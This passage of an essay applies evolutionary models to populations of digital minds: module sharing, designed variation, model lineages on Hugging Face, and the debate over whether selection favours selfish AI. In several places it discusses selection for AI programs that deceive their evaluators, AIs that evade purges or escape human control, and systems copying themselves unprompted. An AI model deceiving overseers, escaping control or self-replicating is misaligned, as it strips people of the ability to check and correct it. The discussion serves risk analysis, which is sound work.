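| Ten times s | 0.2% | about 999 |

A module that gives a 1% advantage therefore needs to move between lineages only about 1% of the time to preserve half the effective lineages. Software updates spread far faster than that, but if a clan refuses to release the module, the transfer rate m is zero.

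Bacterial genomes contain traces of both kinds of sweep. Earlier models predicted that a lineage with a useful gene would usually take over before the gene had spread far to other lineages. *Migration and horizontal gene transfer divide microbial genomes into multiple niches* finds that a short stretch of DNA can instead spread through the whole community if new strains keep arriving from outside. This would explain why some regions of the genome hardly vary in otherwise diverse communities.

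A module sweep leaves the same pattern, with varied minds that all share one part and its faults. If a fraudster finds a weakness in a planning module that every mind has installed, all 1,000 lineages are vulnerable, even though the effective number of lineages is still close to 1,000.

Modules can also spread at their hosts' expense. In the same model, a module that reduces its host's growth by 1% still spreads if m is greater than 1%. Some mobile genes in bacteria burden their hosts in this way. Among digital minds, a skill bundled with a habit of recommending it to others might spread similarly, unless owners compared copies with and without it.

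### A shared code and a varied community

Minds can exchange modules only if they can read them, and the need for a common format can reduce variety. *Collective evolution and the genetic code* (Kalin Vetsigian, Carl Woese and Nigel Goldenfeld, 2006) makes a similar argument about the genetic code, the rules for translating genes into proteins that nearly all organisms share. It proposes that early cells used various codes and exchanged genes freely. A cell with an unusual code would mistranslate most of the genes it received, while a cell with a common code could use innovations from many neighbours, so the common code would become even more common. In the paper's computer model, populations converged on one code when they exchanged genes and kept many codes otherwise.

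The same feedback could operate among digital minds. Suppose 600 lineages use one format for their modules and 400 use another, and each lineage releases one useful module a year. Lineages in the larger group get 600 modules a year, while those in the smaller group get 400. This gives lineages in the smaller group a reason to switch, and each one that does widens the gap.

A model of bacterial competition in *Horizontal gene transfer is predicted to overcome the diversity limit* (Zhu, Hong and Wang, 2024) is more encouraging for variety. It starts from standard equations in which each species inhibits its own growth and that of its rivals. The parameter γ is the effect of a rival relative to that of a member of the same species. When γ is 0.99 for both of two species, and fresh broth replaces the old at a rate of 0.2 an hour, a species with a growth rate of 0.5 an hour can coexist only with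 a rival whose rate is between about 0.493 and 0.508. Outside that range, the faster-growing species drives out the slower one.

Zhu and colleagues then let some of the genes that affect growth move between species. A slow species can pick up a gene that speeds its growth, and a fast species can pick up one that slows it, so their growth rates converge and many more combinations of species can coexist. In one set of simulations, 20 species started with equal growth rates, and random disturbances changed the rates by up to 5%. Diversity collapsed without gene transfer but lasted a long time with it.

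Gene transfer can instead reduce coexistence if a gene helps one species and harms another, or if sharing it makes the species compete more directly. Among digital minds, the equivalents would be a module that suits only some designs and a skill that lets every lineage apply for the same jobs. The main simulations also give every species the same basic growth rate, so all the differences between them come from genes that can move. A lineage that leads because of something it can't or won't pass on would keep its lead.

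In *Microbial diversity and ecological complexity emerging from environmental variation*, Babajanyan, Garushyants and colleagues (2024) study two populations that exchange a single gene. If transfer is equally easy in both directions and the environment is constant, the fitter population still drives out the other. But when the environment oscillates, the two can coexist over a wide range of conditions.

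Sharing modules could delay the loss of lineages even if it couldn't prevent it. In the standard case, the loss depends on the standard deviation of growth rates multiplied by time. If shared modules reduced that standard deviation from 1 percentage point to 0.1, the effective number of lineages would take 1,000 rounds instead of 100 to fall to about 390.

The results about codes and communities are compatible, because one is about the format of exchange and the other is about its users. Bacteria, oak trees and people share nearly the same genetic code, which constrains them very little. A common format for digital minds would reduce their variety very little if it were equally permissive. Current methods of merging networks are much more restrictive, because the networks usually have to descend from the same base model and so start with the same knowledge and flaws. Readable code and records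 can pass between quite different minds. Weng and colleagues' agents exchanged both, and their best agent's improvements still worked when the researchers replaced its underlying language model with one from another developer.

### Minds that dissolve into modules

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how such trade might end. If people learn to isolate parts of emulated minds and connect them to parts of others, modules that follow a common standard will work with more partners and earn more, so minds will adopt the standard. A mind then has little reason to keep its own arithmetic module when it can rent a better one. It might also rent language skills, and eventually hire an executive module to study its goals and manage its affairs. More efficient competitors would gradually displace minds that preferred to do these things themselves. Eventually there might be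 no complete minds left, only a productive network of specialised parts, perhaps without any conscious beings.

The argument assumes that small modules are more efficient than whole minds. Bostrom allows that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. The economics of firms gives one reason to expect it. Companies employ people for work they could buy outside because finding suppliers, explaining the job and checking the results all cost money. A mind that rented every skill would have to find, instruct and check modules for almost every thought, though standard modules would reduce this work.

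Sotala and Valpola's example of a physicist and an economist suggests that some knowledge is valuable because it is in the same mind as other knowledge, where unexpected connections can come up. A mind that doesn't realize a problem involves physics won't know to rent a physics module to solve it.

The experiments with current AI systems suggest that some abilities would be easier to outsource than others. Tools and working methods moved easily between Weng and colleagues' agents. Skills stored in a network's weights were harder to move intact. When Abrantes and colleagues merged the maths specialist with the shopping specialist, the maths specialist's score fell from 74 to 40. Emulations might be even harder to take apart, since brains were under no evolutionary pressure to develop standard connectors. Bostrom's scenario is therefore more plausible for artificial minds designed with separable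 parts than for emulations.

Renting a skill also doesn't eliminate the mind that rents it. People who use calculators instead of doing long division are no less conscious. To reach the outcome Bostrom describes, minds would have to hand over judgement and motivation too, and those that kept them would have to lose out to competitors. This would be most likely where owners valued minds only for their output. A mind with savings could keep some expensive abilities while it could afford the hardware, although its share of the population might shrink.

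If minds did dissolve, competition would be mainly between modules, and counting lineages of whole minds would no longer measure variety well. With ten kinds of module and three competing suppliers of each, there would be 59,049 possible combinations. Yet if the suppliers had equal shares of the market, a fault in any one supplier's module would affect a third of the combinations in use.

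## Variation by design

Merging and module sharing rearrange what minds already contain, but redesign can add something no mind has had, because a person or another mind can work out what would be useful and build it.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described the opposite of designed variation. He called variation blind when the process that produces it has no advance information about which variants will succeed. Blind variation doesn't have to be random. A robot that looks for a lost ring by covering the floor row by row is searching blindly, because the order of the rows has nothing to do with where the ring is. Copying errors are blind too. A bacterium exposed to an antibiotic may mutate more often, but its mutations aren't directed toward resistance.

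Some kinds of inheritance lie between blind variation and design. In Lamarckian inheritance, offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, as a copy of an experienced digital mind would. In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described a related process in cultural evolution, which they called guided variation, in which people copy a technique, improve it by trial and error, and pass on the improved version. In both cases the parent must have the trait before it can pass it on, whereas a designer can give a new mind an ability that its parent never had. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement of a paper on AI evolution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the inheritance of acquired traits and improvement by design as separate reasons why AI systems could evolve faster than organisms.

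Campbell doubted that foresight ever works entirely without blind search. He argued that thinking is itself a kind of trial and error, carried out on ideas instead of in the world. An engineer who tries 1,000 changes in simulation and builds the best one has still searched, but the 999 rejected changes were never built into minds. Selection removes poor variants produced by copying errors after they enter the population. Designers do much of this sorting before a mind exists, so the population may contain far less variety than they considered.

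### Change without selection

Designed changes enter the Price equation through its second term, which measures differences between parents and offspring. If that term is large, a population can change completely even if every mind leaves the same number of copies.

A simple model of guided variation works equally well for design. A designer has a target T for some trait, and each redesign closes a fraction c of the gap between a mind's present trait z and the target:

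new trait = z + c(T − z)

Suppose 1,000 lineages complete an average of 10 tasks an hour, with a standard deviation of 2. Each redesign closes a fifth of the gap between a lineage's rate and a target of 20. After one round the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 1.6. After ten rounds the average is 18.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the minds perform almost identically. No lineage has grown or shrunk, so the selection term is zero throughout and the effective number of lineages is still 1,000.

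Boyd and Richerson pointed out that guided variation, unlike selection, doesn't need existing variety. If all 1,000 minds had started as exact copies completing 10 tasks an hour, selection could not have changed the average, but redesign would still have raised it to 18.9.

Redesign can also increase variety if designers want different things. Suppose each lineage has its own designer, and the designers' targets vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 3. After ten rounds, the standard deviation among the minds is about 2.7, which is more than they started with. It would be almost as large if the minds had all started as exact copies, so designers could turn a population of identical minds into a varied one, though all the minds in it would still belong to one lineage.

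### When designers choose alike

Designers with the same goal may still choose differently if they know different things. Suppose each can install one of three improvements, worth 5%, 4% and 3% in growth. Designers who can measure these gains accurately all install the first, so the effective number of designs is one. If mistakes lead half to install the first, 30% the second and 20% the third, the effective number is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6.

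The differences may not last even then. If a mind can have all three improvements, designers will probably add the missing ones later, so every lineage would end up with the same design. Early choices matter more when one improvement rules out the others, because a lineage would have to undo its first choice to catch up.

Low-fitness valleys also keep lineages apart. Suppose a better design requires changes to three parts, and making only one or two of them would break the mind. If copying produces each change independently about once in a million copies, all three will occur together about once in 10¹⁸ copies. A designer who understands how the parts fit together can make all three changes in a single version.

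Design can reduce variety, because lineages on separate fitness peaks stay different only as long as none can reach the others' peaks. If designers can all see which peak is highest and how to get there, their lineages may all move to it. But designers can also reach peaks that no lineage has occupied, and so create minds unlike any existing type. Lineages would be most likely to converge if one design were clearly best at every job, and most likely to diverge if different jobs required different designs.

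But if Hanson is right that people will manage only limited tweaks to emulations, designers would mostly make small changes to existing types, and the fitness valleys between those types would remain.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers have already modified many AI models, which gives some evidence of how alike their choices are. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means giving a copy extra training. They also make compressed copies that need less memory. One family, descended from an IBM language model, contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies, but only two of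 the fine-tunes have children.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by treating each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short structured description that lists such things as the model's languages, licence and task. They compared the terms in pairs of descriptions, giving more weight to rare terms. Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent (siblings) were, on average, more like each other than either was like the parent.

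Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child shares 90 traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because they have mostly changed different traits. If eight of the ten changes are instead the same in every child and only two are random, each child still shares 90 traits with its parent, but siblings share about 96.

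Among more distant relatives, models of the same generation, such as cousins, also tended to be more alike than models from different generations. On most measures, similarity depended more on the gap in generations than on the number of steps between two models in the family tree. Developers working on separate branches of a family seem to have made many of the same changes.

Laufer and colleagues also found which way some of the changes went:

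- About 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs had different licences. The researchers could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes between them ran in the same direction, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence.
- Children usually supported fewer languages than their parents, and changes of language led overwhelmingly towards English.
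- About 23% of pairs had different tasks, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks.
- A child's model card, the document that explains a model to its users, was on average about half as long as its parent's.

All of these changes count as transmission in the Price equation, so they would have altered the population without any selection.

The study is better evidence of how developers describe their models than of what the models can do. Laufer and colleagues didn't compare the models' weights, and two models with identical descriptions can behave very differently. Some of the likeness between siblings may also come from software that fills in the same fields for every developer, since about 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The similarity analysis also left out merged models, which have more than one parent and might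 connect branches that fine-tuning keeps separate.

### A tree of designs

In Harris's model of evolution, AI systems design their own successors. Each program is a point on an endlessly branching tree, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power to give its successors, and this allocation is the program's fitness. Branches never rejoin or return to an earlier design. Harris thinks this structure suits redesign better than a model based on the small, roughly reversible mutations of biology, because one round of redesign could produce a successor with little in common with its parent. The number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so there would be plenty of room for new designs.

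Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. The simplest tree is a single line, in which each program designs one successor. If every successor is worse than the program before it, fitness keeps falling, because people have only one program to choose from in each generation. The variance in fitness within each generation is therefore zero, so selection has no effect and the whole decline comes from design.

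Immediate fitness is therefore a poor guide to which programs will succeed, and Harris uses a quantity he calls the lineage exponent instead. To calculate it, take the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation, multiply the averages for t generations together, and take the t-th root. If the result settles down as t grows, the value it approaches is the lineage exponent, the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. (Some lineages fluctuate so widely that the result never settles, and for these Harris uses upper and lower limits.)

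Suppose program A has fitness 1.5 and all its descendants have fitness 1.2, while program B has fitness 0.5 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After six generations, B's lineage is slightly larger, and it keeps pulling ahead because it grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation while A's grows by 1.2. B is like a step down into a valley with a higher peak on the other side. Truncation selection would delete B too early, as it does with minds that are still improving.

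A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. If every program has an exponent, any program with a lower exponent than the original program will eventually lose its share of the population. Harris calls this winnowing.

He illustrates it with a binary tree. Every program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and designs each with a probability of one half. The original program has fitness 1. Its successors have fitness 1.5 and 0.5, the next step changes fitness by 0.25 in either direction, and the steps keep halving. A program with fitness f after t steps has a lineage exponent of f + 2^(−t), which is the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. The last column of the table follows from these rules:

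| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent | Share of the population descended from it after four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Its better successor | 1.5 | 2 | 95.7% |
| Its worse successor | 0.5 | 1 | 4.3% |
| Better, then better | 1.75 | 2 | 63.4% |
| Better, then worse | 1.25 | 1.5 | 32.3% |
| Worse, then better | 0.75 | 1 | 3.9% |
| Worse, then worse | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4% |

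Only an unbroken series of better successors keeps the exponent at 2. Every program outside that series eventually loses its share of the population, so the distant future population will descend almost entirely from the better successor in the first generation, its better successor in the second, and so on. Fitness approaches 2, although no program ever reaches it. The programs in this example have no foresight, since they are as likely to design a worse successor as a better one, so all the improvement comes from selection.

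If we count each program in some early generation as the founder of a lineage, the effective number of lineages falls towards one. Many different programs still run at any moment, but nearly all share the same early history and differ only in recent steps.

### Locked copies and a ceiling on fitness

Harris looks for conditions that would prevent a long decline in fitness. One is that every program has some minimum probability, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of fitness will be at least η × f*, where f* is the highest fitness that programs can reach or approach. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, that minimum is just 0.2, and average fitness can keep fluctuating.

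A stronger condition is that every program has at least probability η of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness and will only ever copy itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has a ceiling, average fitness converges to it and nearly all programs end up close to it.

The proof compares how fast locked and unlocked programs can multiply. Suppose the ceiling is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the group of all locked programs with fitness above 1.9. Each of them multiplies by more than 1.9 every generation, and all of its copies stay in the group. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. An unlocked program with fitness above 1.9 may leave more offspring, but at least a tenth of them join the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the population outside. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any threshold between 1.9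 and 2.

Under these conditions, the share of locked copies approaches 100%, so almost the whole population stops redesigning itself. But Harris stresses that convergence in fitness doesn't imply that the programs converge. Part of his reason is technical, because even a locked copy counts as a new point on the tree in each generation, so the distribution of programs over the tree can never settle. He adds that some trees contain competing lines whose shares of the population never settle, even with locking.

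Quite different programs could also be equally fit. Suppose two locked designs both have a fitness of 2 and make up 60% and 40% of the population. Selection won't change their shares, so the effective number of designs stays at about 1.9 until chance removes one of them, which can take a very long time in a large population. Designs with unequal fitness can also coexist for a while near the ceiling. Starting from equal numbers, a design with fitness 2 takes about 9,200 generations to reach a 99% majority over one with fitness 1.999. But the theorem is also compatible with a single design holding nearly every place, so it doesn't determine how many designs will survive.

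Locking achieves much less when fitness has no ceiling. Harris describes a line of programs in which each new program is so much fitter than the last that its offspring outnumber everything that came before. Suppose 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 1% are the next program in the line, and the other 89% are failures with zero fitness. Then failures make up almost 89% of the population in every generation, even as average fitness climbs without limit. Harris proves that average fitness must keep reaching new highs under locking, but he doesn't know whether it can also keep falling back to low levels.

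The failures in this example could all differ from each other, but they leave no descendants. Copies of each breakthrough also vastly outnumber the locked copies of earlier programs, so old designs that would have been safe if improvement had a ceiling shrink to almost none of the population. Whether locked copies preserve a variety of designs therefore depends on how soon improvement stops.

Harris acknowledges that his model is extremely simple. Programs can't communicate, form coalitions, merge, or reuse parts of earlier systems. They also can't change how they design successors in response to what people or other programs are doing, which may be the most important omission for variety. A designer who saw 900 good planners and no good translators might build a translator. A program in the model can't respond this way, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because its fitness doesn't depend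 on how common its type is.

### Who designs and who selects

Designing minds and choosing which ones spread are separate jobs. People could do both, AI systems could do the designing while people choose, or nobody could be in charge of the choosing:

| Source of new variants | What decides which variants spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | People's choices | Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face |
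| AI systems | People's choices | Harris's model |
| People | Survival in an open environment | Computer viruses |
| AI systems | Survival in an open environment | Self-designing AI systems that have escaped human control |

New designs supply variation in all four cases. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that every new model adds to the variation that selection can act on, whether or not its makers intend this. The selection that follows determines which kinds of variety survive.

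The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour AI systems that protect themselves, gain power and accumulate resources. If he is right, these traits would spread even among systems designed for different purposes, so the population could vary in skills while becoming uniform in temperament.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered him in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Their main reason, according to a summary in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, draws on Godfrey-Smith's work: the more that intelligent agents direct evolution from above, the less Darwinian it is. They compare AI development to domestication. People choose which AI systems to copy and can choose docile, obedient ones, so competition between companies needn't produce selfish machines. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying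 Yet?*, the longer version of his case, Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all press for obedient, helpful and cooperative systems.

Domestication could make minds as uniform as the competition Hendrycks describes would. If every customer wants obedience, every lineage will become more obedient. Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about which temperament selection favours, but both describe a strong, shared pressure on temperament.

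Harris describes how people could select for deception without wanting it. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive its evaluators, and the two traits evolve independently. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, both traits rise to their highest attainable levels. The programs could still differ in how they work, but hardly any honest ones would remain. Harris suggests that automated tests might reduce the pressure toward deception, though programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

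### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper about "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

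An ecosystem could be at least as varied as a breeder's stock. A parasite needs a host, so it can last only if the host does too. Boudry mentions Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, parasites that lived off other parasites, and selection that depended on how common each type was. Nobody chose this variety, and much of it would be harmful if the programs were capable minds.

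Trying to eliminate such minds could sharply reduce the number of lineages. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers warn that any imperfect control on reproduction will select for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If only one lineage in a thousand can evade a purge, the 1,000 lineages in the standard case would fall to about one, and its members would all be good at escaping detection.

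Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also question whether breeding describes the present situation. Many AI models are free to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which ones spread. In a passage Boudry quotes, they say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that having many breeders isn't the same as having none. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from many decisions by thousands of people, often without any conscious plan. He argues that all AI systems are less likely to converge on one type if many breeders have different aims, just as people have bred dogs in many directions. Some breeders may want systems that hook users or attack rivals, but he would still call this domestication, because people are choosing the traits.

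This is the strongest argument for variety in the debate, and it agrees with the earlier example in which designers with different targets increased the spread among minds. But it depends on breeders wanting different things. Hugging Face has many independent developers, yet the models they describe still drift together towards English and permissive licences. If breeders all rank minds by the same benchmark, thousands of them will add little variety. Dog breeders also kept their breeds apart by controlling which dogs mated, whereas developers often start from the same few popular models, so their results can have a lot in common even when their purposes differ.

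According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". This might prevent a dangerous ecosystem from forming, but it could also reduce the number of breeders, and a central authority would have one set of rules about what to copy. With many breeders, some variety can survive even if nobody plans it, whereas a central authority would have to approve a wide range of minds deliberately.

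Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a letter in July 2026, arguing that the researchers had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reply that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that some AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could allow a shift from breeding to an uncontrolled ecosystem. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that selecting on behaviour carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

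Variety is also hard to judge from behaviour. A hundred minds fine-tuned from one base model for different jobs may look varied in every test but share a rare flaw, as members of a clan can. Another hundred may score almost the same but reach their answers in quite different ways. The tests don't reveal that difference, though it protects the minds' breeder much better against a shared failure.

Records of descent would help tell these cases apart. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose requiring developers of high-impact AI agents to record the lineage of their systems, including prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage" as well as how capable it is. Voluntary documentation is unlikely to be enough, since about a third of the models Laufer and colleagues examined had no model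 card.

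## Whether the result is a clonal monoculture

The argument that digital minds will end up as copies of one original has five premises:

- One ranking of minds holds for every task, so the lineage that is best at one job is best at all of them.
- A mind's fitness does not depend on how common its type is.
- Lineages grow at least exponentially, so the growth rate per copy doesn't fall as a lineage gets bigger.
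- New rivals arise more slowly than winners spread.
- Losing lineages keep no resources of their own.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) gives the standard result that, among types that replicate independently, only the one with the highest growth rate survives. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, describe something close to this in a digital world made of a row of 32 cells, each with room for one small neural network that had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. A network that dropped its pole died, and a living one could put a slightly altered copy of itself into an empty cell next door. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. Some time after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole,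 and its behaviour soon spread to every cell.

That world had a single task, and being common did not disadvantage a network. Digital minds would probably do many kinds of work, and being common could help or hurt them.

### One ranking for every task

Two types that live on the same resource in the same way can't coexist indefinitely, because the one that does slightly better gradually takes all of it. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that no more types can coexist at equilibrium than there are regulating factors. A regulating factor is anything that affects how fast types grow and changes with their numbers, such as a food that runs short as its eaters multiply. RNA strands, for example, compete for four chemical building blocks. According to *Ecology and Evolution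 in the RNA World*, four blocks can support four kinds of replicator, each consisting of a strand and its complement.

If digital minds competed only for hardware, only one lineage would survive. But they also compete for work, and the demand for each kind of work is a separate limit. As translators multiply, for example, pay falls for translation but not for surgery. A thousand trades could therefore support up to a thousand lineages, provided that different lineages were best at different trades.

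Cheap retraining alone would not let a general mind take over every niche, because specialist lineages can also pay for training once and copy the result. If training a mind for a trade costs as much as running it for ten years, then spread over 100,000 copies it costs less than an hour of running time each. The specialist would still have greater aptitude, by about 0.9 standard deviations in a typical trade in the earlier comparison of one clan with 1,000 lineages. If Hanson's estimates of the spread in human productivity apply, the specialist would do 21 to 25% more work on the same hardware.

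The general clan can still beat specialists with greater aptitude if its size saves it more than their advantage is worth, for example through shared research on its own mind. It would have the best chance in small or short-lived trades, where few copies share the cost of training and a clan that already knows how its members learn can retrain them sooner. Specialists would do better in large, stable trades. If specialists won wherever they had the greater aptitude, about 150 of the 1,000 lineages would be best in at least one of 1,000 trades, and the most generally able lineage would lead in roughly a tenth of the trades.

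The number of niches could also change. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* predicts that a world of clones would make far fewer kinds of product, because its customers would be so alike, and that mass production would make those products several times cheaper. If digital minds buy much of what other digital minds produce, a loss of clans would reduce the variety of work, which would then support fewer clans. New opportunities have the opposite effect. When a species gains access to a new way of life, such as flight, it can rapidly split into many species, a process biologists call adaptive radiation.

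Redesign might also close the gap in aptitude by giving one mind the strengths of every specialist. But even if every lineage reached the same ceiling, none would have an advantage over the others, and Harris stresses that minds can become equally fit without becoming alike.

### Growth laws

Eörs Szathmáry, one of the biologists who described "evolvable AI", has also studied how the speed of growth affects which types survive. von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, write the growth of a type as

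dc/dt = i × cᵖ

where c is the number of copies, i is the type's efficiency, and p is the growth order. Growth is exponential when p is 1, slower than exponential when p is less than 1, and faster when p is more than 1. The number of places is fixed, and every type loses copies at the same rate per copy to make room for new ones.

Growth per copy is i × cᵖ⁻¹. When p is less than 1, this falls as a type becomes more common, so two types, A and B, reach a balance where their growth per copy is equal. The balance is at

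c_A/c_B = (i_A/i_B)^(1/(1 − p))

Suppose A has an efficiency of 0.11 and B has 0.10, so that A is 10% more efficient:

| Growth order | Outcome | What happens to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | Everybody survives | A settles at 55% and B at 45%, whatever their starting numbers |
| 1 | The fittest survives | Starting from equal numbers, A reaches 99% after about 460 rounds |
| 2 | The most common type usually survives | A loses if it starts with 45% of the places but wins if it starts with 48% |

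When p is 2, the type with the higher product of efficiency and starting number wins. To win against a rival with 999 copies, a newcomer with one copy would have to be more than 999 times as efficient. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) confirms that the three outcomes are the same for any number of types.

Chemists found growth of order ½, where the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the population, in short pieces of DNA that copy themselves without enzymes. A new strand tends to stick to the strand it was copied from, and a stuck pair can't copy anything. As the number of strands grows, a larger share of them is stuck. A clan of digital minds would slow its own growth in a similar way if its members mostly competed with each other for customers.

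A clan could also grow faster than exponentially. As it gets bigger, research into its own mind costs less per copy, its reputation spreads, and more developers make modules in its format. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry cite the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that firms based on natural resources have diminishing returns while firms based on knowledge have increasing ones. Digital minds look more like knowledge firms. Increasing returns are bad for variety, and they can allow a mediocre clan that happened to get big first to become a monoculture and remain one.

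Growth only slightly slower than exponential preserves little variety. With p at 0.9, A would hold 72% of the places, but with p at 0.99 it would outnumber B by almost 14,000 to one.

Kovács and colleagues point out that the simple formula wrongly makes extinction impossible, because a type's growth per copy rises without limit as it becomes rare. In their own model, which tracks single and paired strands separately, even a very rare type has a maximum growth rate, and it survives only if that maximum is higher than the rate at which the whole community turns over. They also show that at most one exponentially growing type can persist. In their example of ten types, making one grow exponentially excludes the four with lower maximum rates. The other five can stay, but if the total population then grows, the exponential type accounts for all of the increase.

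Something similar could happen to specialists. Suppose five specialist clans have 100 members each, the most their trades can support, and a general clan that can do almost anything has 500. If the number of places rises from 1,000 to a million and demand for the specialists doesn't grow, the general clan ends up with 999,500 members. No clan has lost a member, but the effective number of lineages has fallen from about 3.3 to 1.001.

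Coexistence also requires each type to limit its own growth more than it limits the growth of the others. If ten clans all sell the same service to the same customers, growth slows for all of them together, and the most efficient clan still displaces the rest.

Chance and scarce resources make coexistence harder. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* (Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi, 2024) simulated ten types of slow-growing replicator in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. Nearly all the types survived when the population was large and their copying rates were similar. Reducing the supply of building blocks intensified competition, and the fittest type could then take over.

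Exponential growth doesn't always lead to a single winner, either. *Struggle for Existence* (2018) shows that everybody survives in a standard model where growth slows to a stop as the population fills its environment. Suppose two lineages start with one mind each in a data centre with 1,000 places, and one grows 1% faster than the other. When the last place fills, they have about 515 and 485 members, and those numbers never change because nobody dies or gives up a place. Selection continues only if someone replaces the existing minds, as an owner who wants the newest edition would.

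### Advantage when rare

Biologists call it negative frequency-dependent selection when a type does better the rarer it is. Such a type increases when scarce and decreases when common, so it tends neither to die out nor to take over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) lists this among the forces that make evolving populations diverge. The BEACON Center, which studies evolution in action, compares it to drivers avoiding a congested highway, who will end up using many different detours if the least-used one is the fastest.

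Suppose clan A would grow three percentage points faster than clan B if they were equally common, but each clan's growth falls by one point for every 10% of the population it holds. The two grow equally fast when A makes up 65% of the population and B 35%. Above 65%, A grows more slowly than B, so its share shrinks. B dies out only if A's advantage when they are equally common is more than ten points.

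The same penalty would preserve only a few of the 1,000 lineages in the standard case. If growth falls by one point for every 10% of the population that a lineage holds, about 26 lineages survive. The largest has roughly 13% of the places, and the effective number is about 15. If growth falls by one point for every 1%, about 180 lineages survive, and the effective number is about 107. Giving rare lineages an advantage can therefore prevent a monoculture even if most lineages still disappear.

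Being common could be a disadvantage for a digital mind if employers wanted a second opinion, since a copy of the mind that gave the first would add little. Opponents in a negotiation or lawsuit would also learn the habits of the most common minds. But employers might prefer familiar types, as Hanson expects, which would make being common an advantage. Which effect is stronger would probably depend on the trade.

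Types can also coexist in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose there are three kinds of negotiator. Bluffers do well against trusting negotiators, who believe what they hear. Checkers, who verify every claim, do well against bluffers. Once bluffers are rare, trusting negotiators do better than checkers because they spend no effort on checking. Each kind becomes common in turn, then declines as the next one spreads.

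If checkers, bluffers and trusting negotiators are evenly matched, their numbers can cycle for a long time in a large population, but chance eventually eliminates one of them. If the checkers disappear, bluffers replace the trusting negotiators and the population becomes uniform. Exact copying would never bring the checkers back, although mutation eventually might.

In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues used three strains of *E. coli* to show how such a cycle can break down. One strain made a poison, the second was sensitive to it, and the third was resistant but grew more slowly than the sensitive strain. All three survived on a plate, where each bacterium competed only with its neighbours. In a well-mixed flask, the poison killed off the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then outgrew the poison-making one. A global labour market in software would be more like the flask, because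 every mind could compete with every other.

### Parasites in digital worlds

When rarity is an advantage, parasites are often the reason, because a parasite that specialises in the most common host has the most victims. Taylor, Dorin and Korb note in *Digital Genesis* (2015) that Nils Aall Barricelli saw parasitism among self-reproducing patterns of numbers on a computer in Princeton as early as the 1950s.

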